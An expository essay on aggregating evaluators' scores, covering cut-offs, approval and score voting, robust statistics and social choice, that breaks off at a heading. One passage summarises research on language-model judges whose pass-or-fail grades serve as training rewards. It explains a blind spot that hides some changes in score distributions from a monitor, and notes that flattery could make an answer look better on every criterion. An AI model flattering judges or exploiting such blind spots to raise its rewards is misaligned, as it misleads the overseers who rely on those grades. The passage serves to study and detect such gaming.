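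The loss is more serious when a low score reflects a problem the other evaluators missed. Suppose four evaluators give option C 80, and the fifth finds a fatal flaw and gives it 0. Option D gets 70, 70, 70, 61 and 61. D wins on the sum, 332 to 320. With a cut-off of 62, C wins by four approvals to three, because the 0 counts the same as each of D's 61s. C also wins on the median and the trimmed mean.

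The sum gets this case right only narrowly. If the other four had each given C 85, its total would have been 340 and it would have won despite its flaw. Because the scale stops at 0, an evaluator who finds a fatal flaw can't always offset high scores from the others. A panel that wants a fatal flaw to rule an option out needs a separate way to report one, such as a veto that the evaluator has to justify. The justification also helps the panel tell a real flaw from a grudge.

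### Changes that no verdict reveals

Halving the distance between each of B's scores and the cut-off of 62 turns the 95s into 78.5s and the 58 into 60. B's total falls by 64 points, but it still has four approvals. Stretching or squeezing the scores around the cut-off never changes the votes, so the same votes can come from a small lead over the cut-off with closely grouped scores or a large lead with scattered ones. An approval share of 80% fits a centre about 8 points above the cut-off with a standard deviation of 10, and also one about 17 points above it with a standard deviation of 20. The efficiency formula avoids this problem by taking σ as known. Galton's committee had to find both the centre and the spread, so it had to vote on two sums.

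Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out what this means when one language model grades another's answers and the grades serve as training rewards. The judge in Cole's model has a hidden score for each criterion, such as soundness or presentation, and reports a pass if the score exceeds that criterion's cut-off. The hidden score is the answer's overall quality times the criterion's sensitivity to quality, plus independent noise. Ordinary improvement changes the mean or spread of overall quality, which moves the scores on all the criteria together.

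Cole then proves a theorem that assumes only normally distributed scores and fixed cut-offs. Two sets of scores produce the same pass-or-fail results, including every pattern of agreement between criteria, if and only if one can be made by stretching the other around the cut-offs. The amount of stretching can differ between criteria. With three grades there are two cut-offs, and no stretch that changes the scores leaves both in place.

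Cole fitted the model to a judge's grades on seven criteria, using 8,192 answers to mathematics problems (the MATH benchmark) and 8,192 to college science problems (SciBench). Cole then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, giving 14 constructed cases. Pass-or-fail results stayed identical in all 14, as the theorem requires. With three possible grades instead of two, the stretch was detectable in every case. With 1,024 answers, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detected it in at least 96.5% of simulated trials. A monitor in real use would do less well, because it would have to estimate the distributions before and after the change, whereas the test was given them exactly.

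Cole constructed these stretches. Four searches through pools of real answers found no naturally occurring exact invisible change. The experiment therefore shows that pass-or-fail grading has a blind spot, but not that training exploits it. The theorem requires fixed cut-offs, but Cole reports that the judge's cut-offs drifted during training on both benchmarks by more than chance would explain.

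The shared-quality model of ordinary improvement failed on a third benchmark, HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. On MATH and SciBench, it predicted changes in pass rates and in agreement between criteria imperfectly, but better than assuming no change. On HealthBench it did worse than that assumption on both measures, with errors of 0.142 against 0.106 for pass rates and 0.149 against 0.080 for agreement. Cole suggests that the criteria may move separately there because the clinical tasks are varied, and does not interpret the model's HealthBench results. The theorem about stretches doesn't depend on shared quality, so it still holds. But the failure weakens any attempt to use departures from the shared-quality pattern as a sign that something has gone wrong.

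Cole recommends asking whether each criterion is fully, partly or not met, and rewarding the answers with 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the normal model, a fourth grade removes no further blind spots. It also adds another cut-off to keep stable, and some grades may contain too few answers to locate their cut-offs. With three grades, only 7% of answers received the middle grade on the criterion where it was rarest. By Max's figures, a fourth grade would still raise the information kept from 0.81 to 0.88, which is a separate reason to add one. How real model judges behave on different scales has to be measured, and Cole did not test judges that give continuous scores.

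The other limit that Cole describes remains however many grades are collected. A change that raises every criterion in proportion to its sensitivity looks exactly like better overall quality. In one constructed pair, the two sets of grades had the same distribution, although the accuracies implied by the model differed by 18.25 percentage points. Flattery that makes an answer seem better on every criterion could have this effect. Detecting such a change takes evidence from outside the scores, such as a check against known correct answers.

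### Random cut-offs

A panel can keep yes-or-no votes and still estimate the average score by giving each evaluator a separate random cut-off. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the panel draws each cut-off uniformly from that range, a score of 0.63 has a 63% chance of reaching its cut-off, so the chance of approval equals the score. The expected share of approvals is therefore the mean score, however the scores are distributed.

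If each evaluator applies one random cut-off to both options, A's expected approvals are 3.15 and B's are 4.38, in proportion to their total scores of 315 and 438. B wins 77% of the time, the options tie 22% of the time, and A wins 1%. If the whole panel shares one random cut-off, the expected approvals are the same, but the options tie 63% of the time and A wins 5%. A shared cut-off makes the result depend more on luck, because separate cut-offs average out across the panel.

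Using approvals instead of raw scores increases the variance. Suppose scores centre on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of a raw average is 0.01/n, and that of the approval share is 0.65 × 0.35/n, or about 0.23/n, so the panel needs about 23 times as many evaluators for the same precision. The panel needs fewer if it records the cut-offs and uses them in the estimate. Kipnis and Duchi show that the efficiency is then the average of φ²/[Φ(1 − Φ)] over the cut-offs. Here that is about 0.18, so the panel needs between five and six times as many evaluators as with raw scores. Unlike the plain approval share, this method requires the panel to know the shape and spread of the scores.

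Random cut-offs also lose some of the protection against outliers that a well-placed cut-off provides, because they give an unbiased estimate of the mean, including any error an outlier introduces. In the original panel of five, four evaluators put X six points above Y and the fifth gave Y a stray 100. With random cut-offs, each of the four approves X but not Y only 6% of the time, while the fifth approves Y but not X 37% of the time. Y wins 29% of the time and X 15%, with ties the rest of the time.

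### The worst case with many options

Efficiency measures the average loss under an assumed bell curve. Social choice theorists also use *distortion*, which assumes no distribution. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio between the total value of the best available outcome and the total value of the outcome the rule picks, over all the preferences that fit the votes. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick an outcome with the highest total value.

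In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (2021), Benadè, Nath, Procaccia and Shah apply this measure to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They assume that each voter divides one unit of value among m projects. A threshold approval vote lists every project worth at least t to the voter. With t = 1/10, for example, the ballot could ask voters to imagine sharing 1,000 points among the projects and to select every project that would get at least 100.

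Their bounds describe how distortion grows with m. In the table, O marks an upper limit on the growth, Ω a lower limit and Θ both, ignoring constant factors. A random rule may choose projects by lottery, in which case the bounds apply to expected value.

| Ballot | Random rule | Deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best affordable set of projects | Ω(m) | Ω(2ᵐ/√m), O(m·2ᵐ) |
| Ranking by value | Ω(√m), O(√m log m) | Θ(m²) |
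| Approval, fixed threshold | Ω(√m) | O(m²) at t = 1/m; unbounded for t > 1/(m − 1) |
| Approval, random threshold | Ω(log m/log log m), O(log² m) | not studied |

Picking one project at random, without any votes, has a distortion of at most m, so a ballot is useful only if it does better. Asking voters for their best affordable set still gives a distortion that grows at least linearly with m.

With any fixed threshold t, the ballots may not show which project is best, because the values that matter can all lie on one side of t. If t is at most 1/√m, every voter may approve the same √m/2 + 1 projects, of which one is worth 1/2 to everybody and the rest only 1/√m each. If t is higher, every voter may approve nothing, although one project is worth 1/√m to each of them and the others about 1/m. A rule without a lottery can do even worse. With t just above 1/(m − 1), all the ballots may be blank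 and the rule may pick a project that nobody values. Blank ballots are impossible at t = 1/m, because a voter's m values add up to 1 and so can't all be below 1/m.

Drawing the approval threshold at random limits how far, on average, the chosen project falls short of the best one. Suppose each project costs the whole budget, so that only one can win. The rule draws a threshold t from 1/m, 2/m, 4/m and so on up to 1/2, and picks the project with the most approvals. Each voter's value for the best project, unless it is below 1/m, lies between one of these thresholds and its double. When the rule draws that threshold, the winner has at least as many approvals as the best project, and each approval is worth at least half the value that any voter in that range places on the best project. There are log₂ m equally likely thresholds, so the expected value is at least about 1/(2 log₂ m) of the best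 possible, which gives a distortion of O(log m). When costs differ, the rule also has to guess which price range the good projects are in, and the bound rises to O(log² m).

Growth rates matter less for a short list of options, so this comparison is of little use to a panel choosing among ten. With 1,024 projects, the construction against fixed thresholds forces a distortion of at least 8.5, while a random threshold is only guaranteed to limit it to about 20. These bounds don't show which is better. With about a million projects, the figures are 256 and 40, and the random threshold is clearly better.

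*Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) reports lower distortion than Benadè and colleagues when projects' values simply add up, and it also covers projects whose values overlap. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) studies matching people to items. It gives people several thresholds instead of one and proves tight bounds that improve as the number of thresholds grows.

Average losses look far smaller than worst-case ones. Benadè and colleagues took ballots from Boston's 2015 and 2016 participatory budgeting elections, which had ten projects each, and generated random voter values consistent with those ballots. Their deterministic rules, which minimise distortion on the ballots at hand, lost 2 to 3% of the best possible value, and threshold approval lost the least. They used a fixed threshold tuned on separate data, because the random one is designed for the worst case.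 Nobody asked Boston's voters how much they valued each project, so these figures estimate the real losses only if the voters' values resemble the simulated ones.

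## When compressing scores beats averaging them

A cut-off at the centre of the scores loses over a third of the information when every evaluator is honest, but it limits the harm when one of them is badly wrong. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between a rule's estimate and the truth, captures both effects. It equals the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. Compression beats averaging when it removes more squared bias than it adds variance.

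### Scores from somewhere else

In the usual model of bad scores, a share 1 − ε of the scores follows a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and the remaining share ε can come from any other distribution. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) calls this the standard way of thinking about contamination. John Tukey surveyed sampling from such mixtures in 1960, and Huber built a theory of estimation on them in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), which describes the most robust estimators for this model as intermediaries between the mean and the median.

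Suppose the bad scores all lie D standard deviations above μ. They shift the mean by εD standard deviations, which grows with D without limit. The median shifts to a point b, in standard deviations above μ, with half of all scores below it. The bad scores are all above b, so the honest ones must supply that half:

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

D no longer appears in the equation. When ε is small, b is about 1.25ε, because the bell curve has a height of 0.4 at its centre and the area under it between the centre and b has to be ε/2.

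An approval count behaves in much the same way. With the cut-off at μ, half of the honest evaluators and all of the bad ones approve, which gives an approval share of 1/2 + ε/2. The panel can turn that share into an estimate by finding how far above the cut-off a bell curve must be centred to produce it. That distance is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2), again about 1.25ε.

| Share of bad scores | Mean, D = 5 | Mean, D = 10 | Median | Estimate from approvals |
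|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The figures are biases in standard deviations. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, shows that the median has the smallest possible worst-case bias of any rule whose result rises by a constant when every score rises by that constant. The approval estimate seems to do better only because its cut-off is set at the right answer, which a real panel wouldn't know.

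Adding evaluators reduces the variance of every rule but not these biases, so the case for compression gets stronger as the panel grows. If 5% of scores are bad and lie 3 standard deviations out, the median has a smaller mean squared error than the mean once the panel has more than about 20 members. If only 1% are bad, the panel needs about 700 members.

### One bad score among nine

Panels of 700 are rare, so this example uses nine evaluators. Eight make independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ninth gives a score exactly D above the truth. The mean of the nine scores has a bias of D/9 and a variance of 8/81, so its mean squared error is (8 + D²)/81. If all nine evaluators were like the first eight, it would be 1/9, or about 0.111.

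The median of nine scores is the fifth lowest. Türkyılmaz (2009), in *Order Statistics in Outlier Models*, shows that when one score is far above the rest, the median is the fifth lowest of the eight good ones. This median is too high by 0.15 on average, and its mean squared error is 0.210. The median of seven good scores has exactly the same mean squared error, so one wild score increases the median's error as much as removing two evaluators from the panel would.

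With the cut-off at the true centre, the bad score does not change the approval estimate's mean squared error. Each honest vote is then a coin toss, and the bad evaluator replaces one toss with a vote that is always heads. Because the squared error is symmetric between heads and tails, its average over the other eight tosses is the same whether the ninth vote is heads or tails.

| Rule | Nine honest scores | One bad, D = 2 | One bad, D = 3 | One bad, D = 5 | Two bad, both D = 5 |
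|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.210 | 0.407 | 1.321 |
| Trimmed mean (one off each end) | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.934 |
| Median | 0.166 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.344 |
| Estimate from approvals, cut-off at the centre | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.271 |

The mean is best until the bad score is a little over 2 standard deviations out, where the trimmed mean overtakes it. The median overtakes it at 3.0. For the approval estimate, the large-sample formula gives an error of π/18, or 0.175, which means it overtakes the mean at 2.5. The exact calculation gives 3.1, partly because of how it handles unanimous votes, which the formula ignores. Nine approvals out of nine would imply an infinitely high centre, so the table counts a unanimous vote as 8.5 out of 9. Adding half a vote to each side of every count instead gives an error of 0.169 and a crossing point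 of 2.4. A fair summary of the crossing point is 2.5 standard deviations, give or take 0.5.

Balakrishnan (2007), in *Permanents, Order Statistics, Outliers, and Robustness*, reports a similar pattern for panels of ten, in a version where the bad score also has ordinary noise around D. When D is 2, the mean's error is 0.140, the trimmed mean's 0.133 and the median's 0.165. When D is 3, they are 0.190, 0.145 and 0.171. With no bad score, trimming one score from each end gives an error only 5% higher than the mean's, while the median's error is 38% higher.

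Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, measured "protection", the fraction by which a rule cuts the mean squared error when a bad score is present. In the panel of nine with D at 5, the median's protection is 48% and the trimmed mean's is 58%. When no score is bad, both rules are less accurate than averaging. If bad scores lie 4 standard deviations out, the median breaks even with averaging when about 5% of scores are bad (ignoring panels with two bad scores). The trimmed mean breaks even at 0.6%, so it is clearly better than averaging when 5% are bad.

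The last column is the reason to still consider the median or a cut-off, because trimming one score from each end leaves the second bad score in the average.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

These results favour the approval estimate because they put the cut-off exactly at the truth. If the cut-off is one standard deviation too high, the large-sample error with nine honest evaluators rises from 0.175 to 0.253. A bad score above the cut-off raises it further, to 0.374. Only 16% of honest evaluators approve, so one false approval shifts the estimate a long way. The mean then does better until the bad score is 4.7 standard deviations from the truth. A bad score below the cut-off hardly matters, because it joins the 84% who don't approve. The error is then 0.230, and the mean does better only until the bad score is 3.3 standard deviations from the truth.

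These errors are rough estimates because the panel is so small. In 21% of honest panels nobody approves, and the estimate then depends entirely on the value assigned to zero approvals. Counting zero as half a vote gives an error of 0.18, and a quarter of a vote gives 0.28.

Choosing between two options avoids the problem, because the panel only has to compare counts. In the earlier pair, X's scores centre on 65 and Y's on 59, with a standard deviation of 10. This time there are nine evaluators, and a coin toss settles ties. A stray 100, 4.1 standard deviations above Y's centre, then replaces one of Y's nine scores.

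| Rule | X wins, all scores honest | X wins, one stray 100 for Y | Stray score at which the count overtakes the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 90% | 62% | |
| Approval count, cut-off 52 | 79% | 75% | 85 |
| Approval count, cut-off 62 | 84% | 77% | 83 |
| Approval count, cut-off 72 | 79% | 59% | 103 |

With the cut-off midway between the two options, the count becomes better than the sum when the stray score reaches 83, or 2.4 standard deviations above Y's centre. This agrees with the large-sample figure and doesn't depend on a convention about empty counts. With the cut-off at 72, the stray score would have to reach 103, which is above the form's maximum, so the sum is the better choice whatever score the ninth evaluator gives.

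A cut-off that is too low does less damage here than one that is too high, because the stray score is inflated. Most honest evaluators approve Y at 52, so the false approval usually replaces a real one. A panel that mainly fears inflated scores should therefore lean towards a lower cut-off, and one that mainly fears sabotage should lean towards a higher one.

### Simulations that disagree

The panel of nine has one known kind of bad score. *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (Ge, Böttcher and colleagues, 2024) simulates something closer to a funding committee, where the best rule changed with the costs of the projects and the size of the errors. Thirty projects have true values from 1 to 30, and the budget covers half their total cost. Each project has a type between 0 and 10, and each group of evaluators has an expertise on the same scale. A group's estimate is the project's true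 value plus a random error, whose standard deviation is the distance between the project's type and the group's expertise. The panel combines the estimates by one of twelve methods, then buys the set of projects that looks most valuable.

The Borda count is the method that compresses scores to ranks. Each group gives its favourite of the thirty projects 29 points, the next 28, and so on down to 0. When the projects cost the same, the Borda count did about as well as the other methods and slightly better than the mean. When Ge and colleagues quadrupled the errors, using three groups, nearly every method did worse in the equal-cost case, and the Borda count's results worsened least among the methods that did worse.

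When the more valuable projects were also cheaper, the Borda count fell behind nearly every other method at the original error level. The reason is easiest to see in an example that Ge and colleagues give, with no errors at all. A budget of 1 must cover some of three projects:

- Project 1 is worth 10 and costs 0.1.
- Project 2 is worth 2 and costs 1.
- Project 3 is worth 1 and costs 0.9.

Projects 1 and 3 are the best purchase, worth 11 together. Project 1 offers 100 units of value per unit of cost and project 2 offers 2, but ranking turns these into 2 points and 1 point. The method then multiplies each project's points by its cost to estimate its total value, which gives 0.2 for project 1 and 1 for project 2. The panel therefore buys only project 2, which is worth 2.

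The Borda count failed much less badly in the full simulation, where it still achieved between 404 and 417 out of a possible 420. With quadrupled errors, it beat the mean even when costs fell with value, provided the groups' expertise was widely spread.

Yes-or-no voting (an approval count) did very badly. With three groups and equal costs, it scored between 245 and 269 out of a possible 345, when picking fifteen projects at random would average about 232. The cut-off was 0 and every project was worth at least 1, so most projects got a yes from everybody and the count could not separate them. It was one of the few methods that improved when the errors quadrupled, to between 267 and 277, because larger errors broke some of the ties. This is poor evidence against approval counts in general, since no sensible panel would set the cut-off below every option. It does show how much a panel picking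 fifteen projects out of thirty can lose by setting a bad cut-off.

*Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024), the earlier model by Böttcher and Klingebiel that Ge and colleagues extended, also found that majority voting does poorly when a budget forces the organisation to be highly selective, and that ranking does best. It contrasts this with a 2013 finding by Csaszar and Eggers that majority voting usually beats averaging when an organisation approves or rejects projects one at a time. The two results are compatible because a panel judging a single project only has to accept or reject it, whereas a panel with a tight budget has to order the good projects, and a cut-off discards that ordering.

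Expert surveys offer a clearer case for compression. Political scientists often ask experts to place parties on a scale from 0 to 10 and then average the answers. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018) simulated this in *When Experts Disagree* with 100 parties and panels of 5, 10, 15 or 20 experts, 1,000 times for each panel size. According to their *Appendix* (2018), each simulated expert shifts the scale by up to 2 points, stretches or shrinks it by up to 30%, and adds random noise that is larger for some parties than for others. The simulation then rounds the answers and limits them to the range from 0 to 10. The median recovered the true positions almost perfectly, while the mean was biased. Adding experts made the mean less noisy but no less biased.

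The ends of the scale cause this. If a party's true position is 10, the top of the scale, experts can err only downwards. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2, the half who would have gone above 10 answer 10 instead, so the median is still 10 but the mean falls to about 9.2. The mode, or most common answer, was also better than the mean, although it began to overshoot with 20 experts.

In a second simulation, some experts saw some of the extreme parties on the opposite side of the scale, so that a party at 8 looked like a party at 2. All three summaries then underestimated the truth, the mean by far the most. This simulation can't show whether a dissenting minority is right, because Lindstädt and colleagues defined the truth as the majority's reading of the scale.

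The choice of summary also mattered in real data. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, switching from the mean to the median or the mode changed the order of at least one pair of parties in 20 to 50% of countries, depending on the year and the issue. Lindstädt and colleagues also reran a published study of how citizens update their views of parties' positions on Europe. The main coefficient was 0.263 with the mean, 0.150 with the median and 0.107 with the mode, and it was statistically significant only with the mean. They did not conclude that the original result was wrong, because the study's other measure of party positions probably contains errors too.

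Another alternative to averaging is a statistical model that estimates each expert's reliability and use of the scale. *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* compares such models with the mean. The two perform similarly when experts differ little in these respects, and the models do better when experts differ a lot.

### Errors that evaluators share

Everything so far assumes that most evaluators are roughly right. Suppose instead that five of the nine misread the same table in a grant proposal and score it 5 standard deviations too high. The mean ends up 2.8 standard deviations too high, but the median ends up 3.8 too high, because it lands on the lowest of the five bad scores. Compression favours the majority's view, so it can do worse than averaging when the majority is wrong.

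Milder forms of agreement in error reduce what any panel can achieve. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, or nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

A panel of m independent evaluators has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent evaluators,

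m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits the idea to a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler and concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. With ρ = 0.3, nine evaluators are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. The equivalent number of independent evaluators never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) applies the same assumption of equal correlation to the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters to study how fast the average forecast improves as respondents are added.

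The formula also shows why compression can't reduce error that the evaluators share. When ρ is positive, each error can be split into a common part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part moves every score, and therefore both the mean and the median, by the same amount. With nine evaluators, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the mean's variance is 0.3 + 0.7/9 = 0.378, and the median's is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.166 = 0.416. The median's variance is only 10% higher than the mean's, compared with 49% higher when the errors are independent. The gap narrows because most of the remaining error is shared, and neither rule can reduce it.

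A panel can't detect an error its members share by checking whether they agree. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with what later happened and found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs. Cooke also found that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict, which is an argument for some compression.

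### When the outlier knows best

Shared error is also a reason to listen to a lone dissenter. Suppose eight evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 because they all rely on the same out-of-date review. The ninth evaluator has done the experiment, and their errors are independent of the others' and have a standard deviation of 2 points. When the review is badly wrong, the ninth score will look like an outlier, and every rule that compresses scores will limit its influence.

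A panel that knows how accurate its members are can do much better. A weighted average of independent estimates has the smallest variance when each weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that evaluator's error. The average of the eight has a variance of 56.25, from the formula above, and the ninth score has a variance of 4, so the best weights are 7% for the average of the eight and 93% for the ninth score. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 1.9 points, compared with 6.7 points for the plain average of all nine. Even if the panel overlooks the correlation and treats all nine as independent, it gives the ninth a weight of 76% and has a typical error of 2.4 points.

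Ge and colleagues found the same thing in their simulation. Weighting by 1/σ² was the best of the twelve methods for both cost structures, with the original errors and with quadrupled ones. Assigning each project to the group with the closest expertise came next, but its performance dropped sharply when the simulation sent some projects to a random group, so that with three groups the right one judged a project only two-thirds of the time. Weighting degraded less because it fell back on the plain mean for projects with misjudged expertise.

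In practice, a panel has to estimate its evaluators' accuracy from past cases with known answers. With ten such cases per evaluator, the estimate of σᵢ² is typically off by about 45%, and estimating the correlation between each pair of evaluators adds more error. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives such estimation error as one explanation of why simple averages perform so well compared with weighted ones when there are few past cases.

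Accuracy weights also undo the protection that compression provides. If the evaluator with a 93% weight mistypes a score and makes it 40 points too high, the result rises by 37 points, compared with 4.4 under the plain average.

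## Approval voting and score voting in social choice theory

Voters have no track record for setting accuracy weights, and many elections have no correct answer. Social choice theorists therefore give every voter the same weight, and study what a ballot should let a voter express and how to combine the ballots.

Cardinals elected popes with approval ballots between 1294 and 1621, and Greece used them for parliamentary elections from 1864 to 1923. Robert Weber coined the name "approval voting" in 1971, and the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn published a fuller account in 1978. Several learned societies then adopted the method for their elections, including the Mathematical Association of America in 1986. Fargo, North Dakota, became the first American city to adopt it in 2018, and a state ban ended its use there in April 2025.

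Warren Smith proposed score voting in 2000 under the name "range voting". In *The case for utilitarian voting*, Hillinger (2005) treats approval voting, range voting and a version with the grades −1, 0 and 1 as one family of rules that differ only in the grades they allow. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Hillinger replies that the theorem concerns rankings, and that voting should use grades instead.

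### Why agreement between groups leads to adding

Suppose two districts vote separately on the same options and X wins in both. It would be odd if X lost when the ballots were pooled. Theorists use the name consistency, or reinforcement, for the condition that rules this out. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) defines it as the requirement that if two groups with no members in common share at least one winner, the combined group's winners are exactly the ones they share.

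Adding always satisfies consistency, because an option's total over both groups is the sum of its two totals. With approval ballots, counting approvals is the only rule that satisfies consistency and two other mild conditions. Fishburn published a characterisation of this kind in 1978. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives a version in which the other two conditions are faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, the winners are the options that voter approves. Cancellation means that if every option has the same number of approvals, they all tie.

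The proof starts with any pile of ballots, P. Let R be the pile made by reversing each ballot in P, so that it approves exactly the options the original left out. Let S be the pile made by splitting each ballot in P into ballots with one approval each, so that a ballot for X and Y becomes one for X and another for Y. P and R together give every option one approval per original voter, as do S and R, so by cancellation all the options tie in both P + R and S + R.

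All three piles together are P combined with a pile in which everything ties, so by consistency their winners are the winners of P. They are also S combined with a pile in which everything ties, so their winners are the winners of S. P and S therefore have the same winners. Two piles with the same approval counts produce the same S, so the winners depend only on the counts.

The last step is to show that the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose X has three approvals and Y and Z have two each. Those counts could have come from three ballots, two approving all three options and one approving only X. By faithfulness, each of the first two ballots alone produces a three-way tie, and the third alone makes X the winner. Only X wins on all three ballots, so by consistency it wins overall. The same construction works for any counts.

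Without cancellation, an approval need not be worth one point. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) characterises a family of consistent rules, called size approval voting, in which an approved option gets fewer points the more options the voter approves. For example, if a voter approves four options, each could get a quarter of a point.

But no consistent rule can always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, as Young and Levenglick proved in 1978. One known proof needs 13 voters, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* shows that the conflict remains with fewer. Approval voting avoids the conflict only when every voter sorts the options into good and bad, with no finer preferences. X's lead over Y in approvals is then the number of voters who prefer X minus the number who prefer Y, so the approval winner never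 loses a head-to-head vote.

### Adding grades

Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, extends the analysis to ballots with grades. Suppose the grades run from 0 to 1 and there are at least three voters. Four conditions then force a rule to rank options by

val(s₁) + val(s₂) + … + val(sₙ),

where val is some continuous, increasing function. The first condition is that voters are interchangeable. The second, strong Pareto, is that an option ranks above another if every voter grades it at least as high and some voter grades it higher. The third is that small changes in grades don't cause jumps in the ranking. The fourth, separability, is that a voter who gives two options the same grade has no effect on which of the two ranks higher. Consistency across groups implies separability.

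Repeated halving recovers the function val from the rule. With val(0) = 0 and val(1) = 1, if an option with two grades of g ties with an option graded 0 and 1, then 2val(g) = 0 + 1, so val(g) = 1/2. Repeating the step between 0 and g gives the grade worth 1/4, and so on. Continuity then determines the remaining values. Macé compares this to finding how mass is spread along an uneven stick using only a pair of scales.

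Two more conditions make val(s) equal to s, which is plain score voting. Ties must remain ties when every grade s becomes 1 − s, and also when every grade shrinks by the same factor. The second condition excludes gentle compression. Macé describes a rule that meets every condition except that one, with val(s) = 2s² up to a half and 1 − 2(1 − s)² above it. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens towards both ends, like a smoothed version of clipping. Under this rule, two grades of 1/2 tie with a 0 and a 1. If every voter halves their grades, the tie breaks, because the first option has two grades of 1/4, worth 1/4 in total, and the second has a 0 and a 1/2, worth 1/2.

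The argument for adding scores therefore doesn't settle whether to compress them first. Defending the raw sum on principle requires explaining why a tie should remain a tie when the scores are shrunk, and that requirement is much less compelling than consistency. A hard cut-off departs further from Macé's conditions, because it meets neither strong Pareto nor the condition on jumps, but it still adds the resulting values.

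When grades come from a finite list, which can be words, Macé needs only strong Pareto and compensation to single out the rule that gives one point per step. Compensation requires that an option's standing stay the same if one voter raises it by one step and another lowers it by one step. This is a strong assumption for words, since it makes the step from Poor to Fair worth exactly as much as the step from Good to Excellent.

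### Where voters put their own cut-offs

In an approval election each voter sets a private cut-off, whereas the organiser fixed the cut-off for the panels in earlier sections. In a common model, each voter approves every candidate they value above the average of their own valuations. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) uses this model for sincere voters. Here are three voters who use a 100-point scale very differently.

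| | X | Y | Z | Voter's average | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh voter | 45 | 25 | 20 | 30 | X |
| Cautious voter | 58 | 54 | 53 | 55 | X |
| Generous voter | 65 | 95 | 65 | 75 | Y |
| Sum | 168 | 174 | 138 | | |

X wins by two approvals to one, although Y wins on the sum. If the organiser sets a fixed cut-off, the result varies erratically with its value. At 50, the harsh voter approves neither option and the other two approve both, so the options tie. At 60, the generous voter approves both and the others approve neither, so the options tie again. At 70, Y wins with the only approval. A cut-off of 56 would make X win, but the organiser would have to guess it.

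If a voter's cut-off for approval is their own average score, adding ten points to every score or doubling every score doesn't change which options they approve, because the average changes in the same way.

If voters approve the options they score above their own average, approval voting between two options becomes a majority vote, because each voter's preferred option is always above their average. In the original panel of five, X then beats Y by four votes to one despite the stray 100, and nobody has to set a cut-off in the narrow gap around 62. Using each voter's own cut-off also fixes the case in which four evaluators gave B 95 and A 63 but A won at a cut-off of 62, since B now wins by four to one. It doesn't help the evaluator who found a fatal flaw in option C, who is still outvoted four to one.

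Rescaling is another way to remove these differences. *Relative utilitarianism*, which Dhillon and Mertens characterised in 1999, rescales each voter's scores linearly so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the rescaled scores for each option. For the scores in the table, the totals are 2 for X, 1.4 for Y and 0 for Z.

Rescaling each voter's values to run from 0 to 1 preserves how good the middling options are, while approval rounds them up or down. Suppose three voters value X at 100, Y at 45 and Z at 0, while two others value Y at 100 and the rest at 0. Y wins after rescaling, by 3.35 to 3, because the first three voters each give it 0.45. If voters instead approve the options they value above their own average, X wins by three to two, because 45 is just below the first three voters' average of 48.3.

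Both methods make a voter's contribution depend on which options are on the ballot. If an option W is added to the table and all three voters score it 0, their averages fall to 22.5, 41.25 and 56.25. The harsh voter now approves Y as well as X, and the other two approve everything except W. X and Y tie at three approvals each, so X no longer wins outright. With rescaling, X stays ahead of Y, but its lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. Adding W doesn't change the other options' raw score totals.

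Macé proves that a rule can rank options by their own grades alone only if its choice between two options does not depend on the grades of the others. Rescaling violates this condition. Macé also doubts that rescaling is appropriate where voters already share a common scale. In the table, for instance, rescaling turns the cautious voter's four-point preference for X over Y into 0.8 of a vote, while the generous voter's 30-point preference for Y counts as 1.

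### Medians in place of sums

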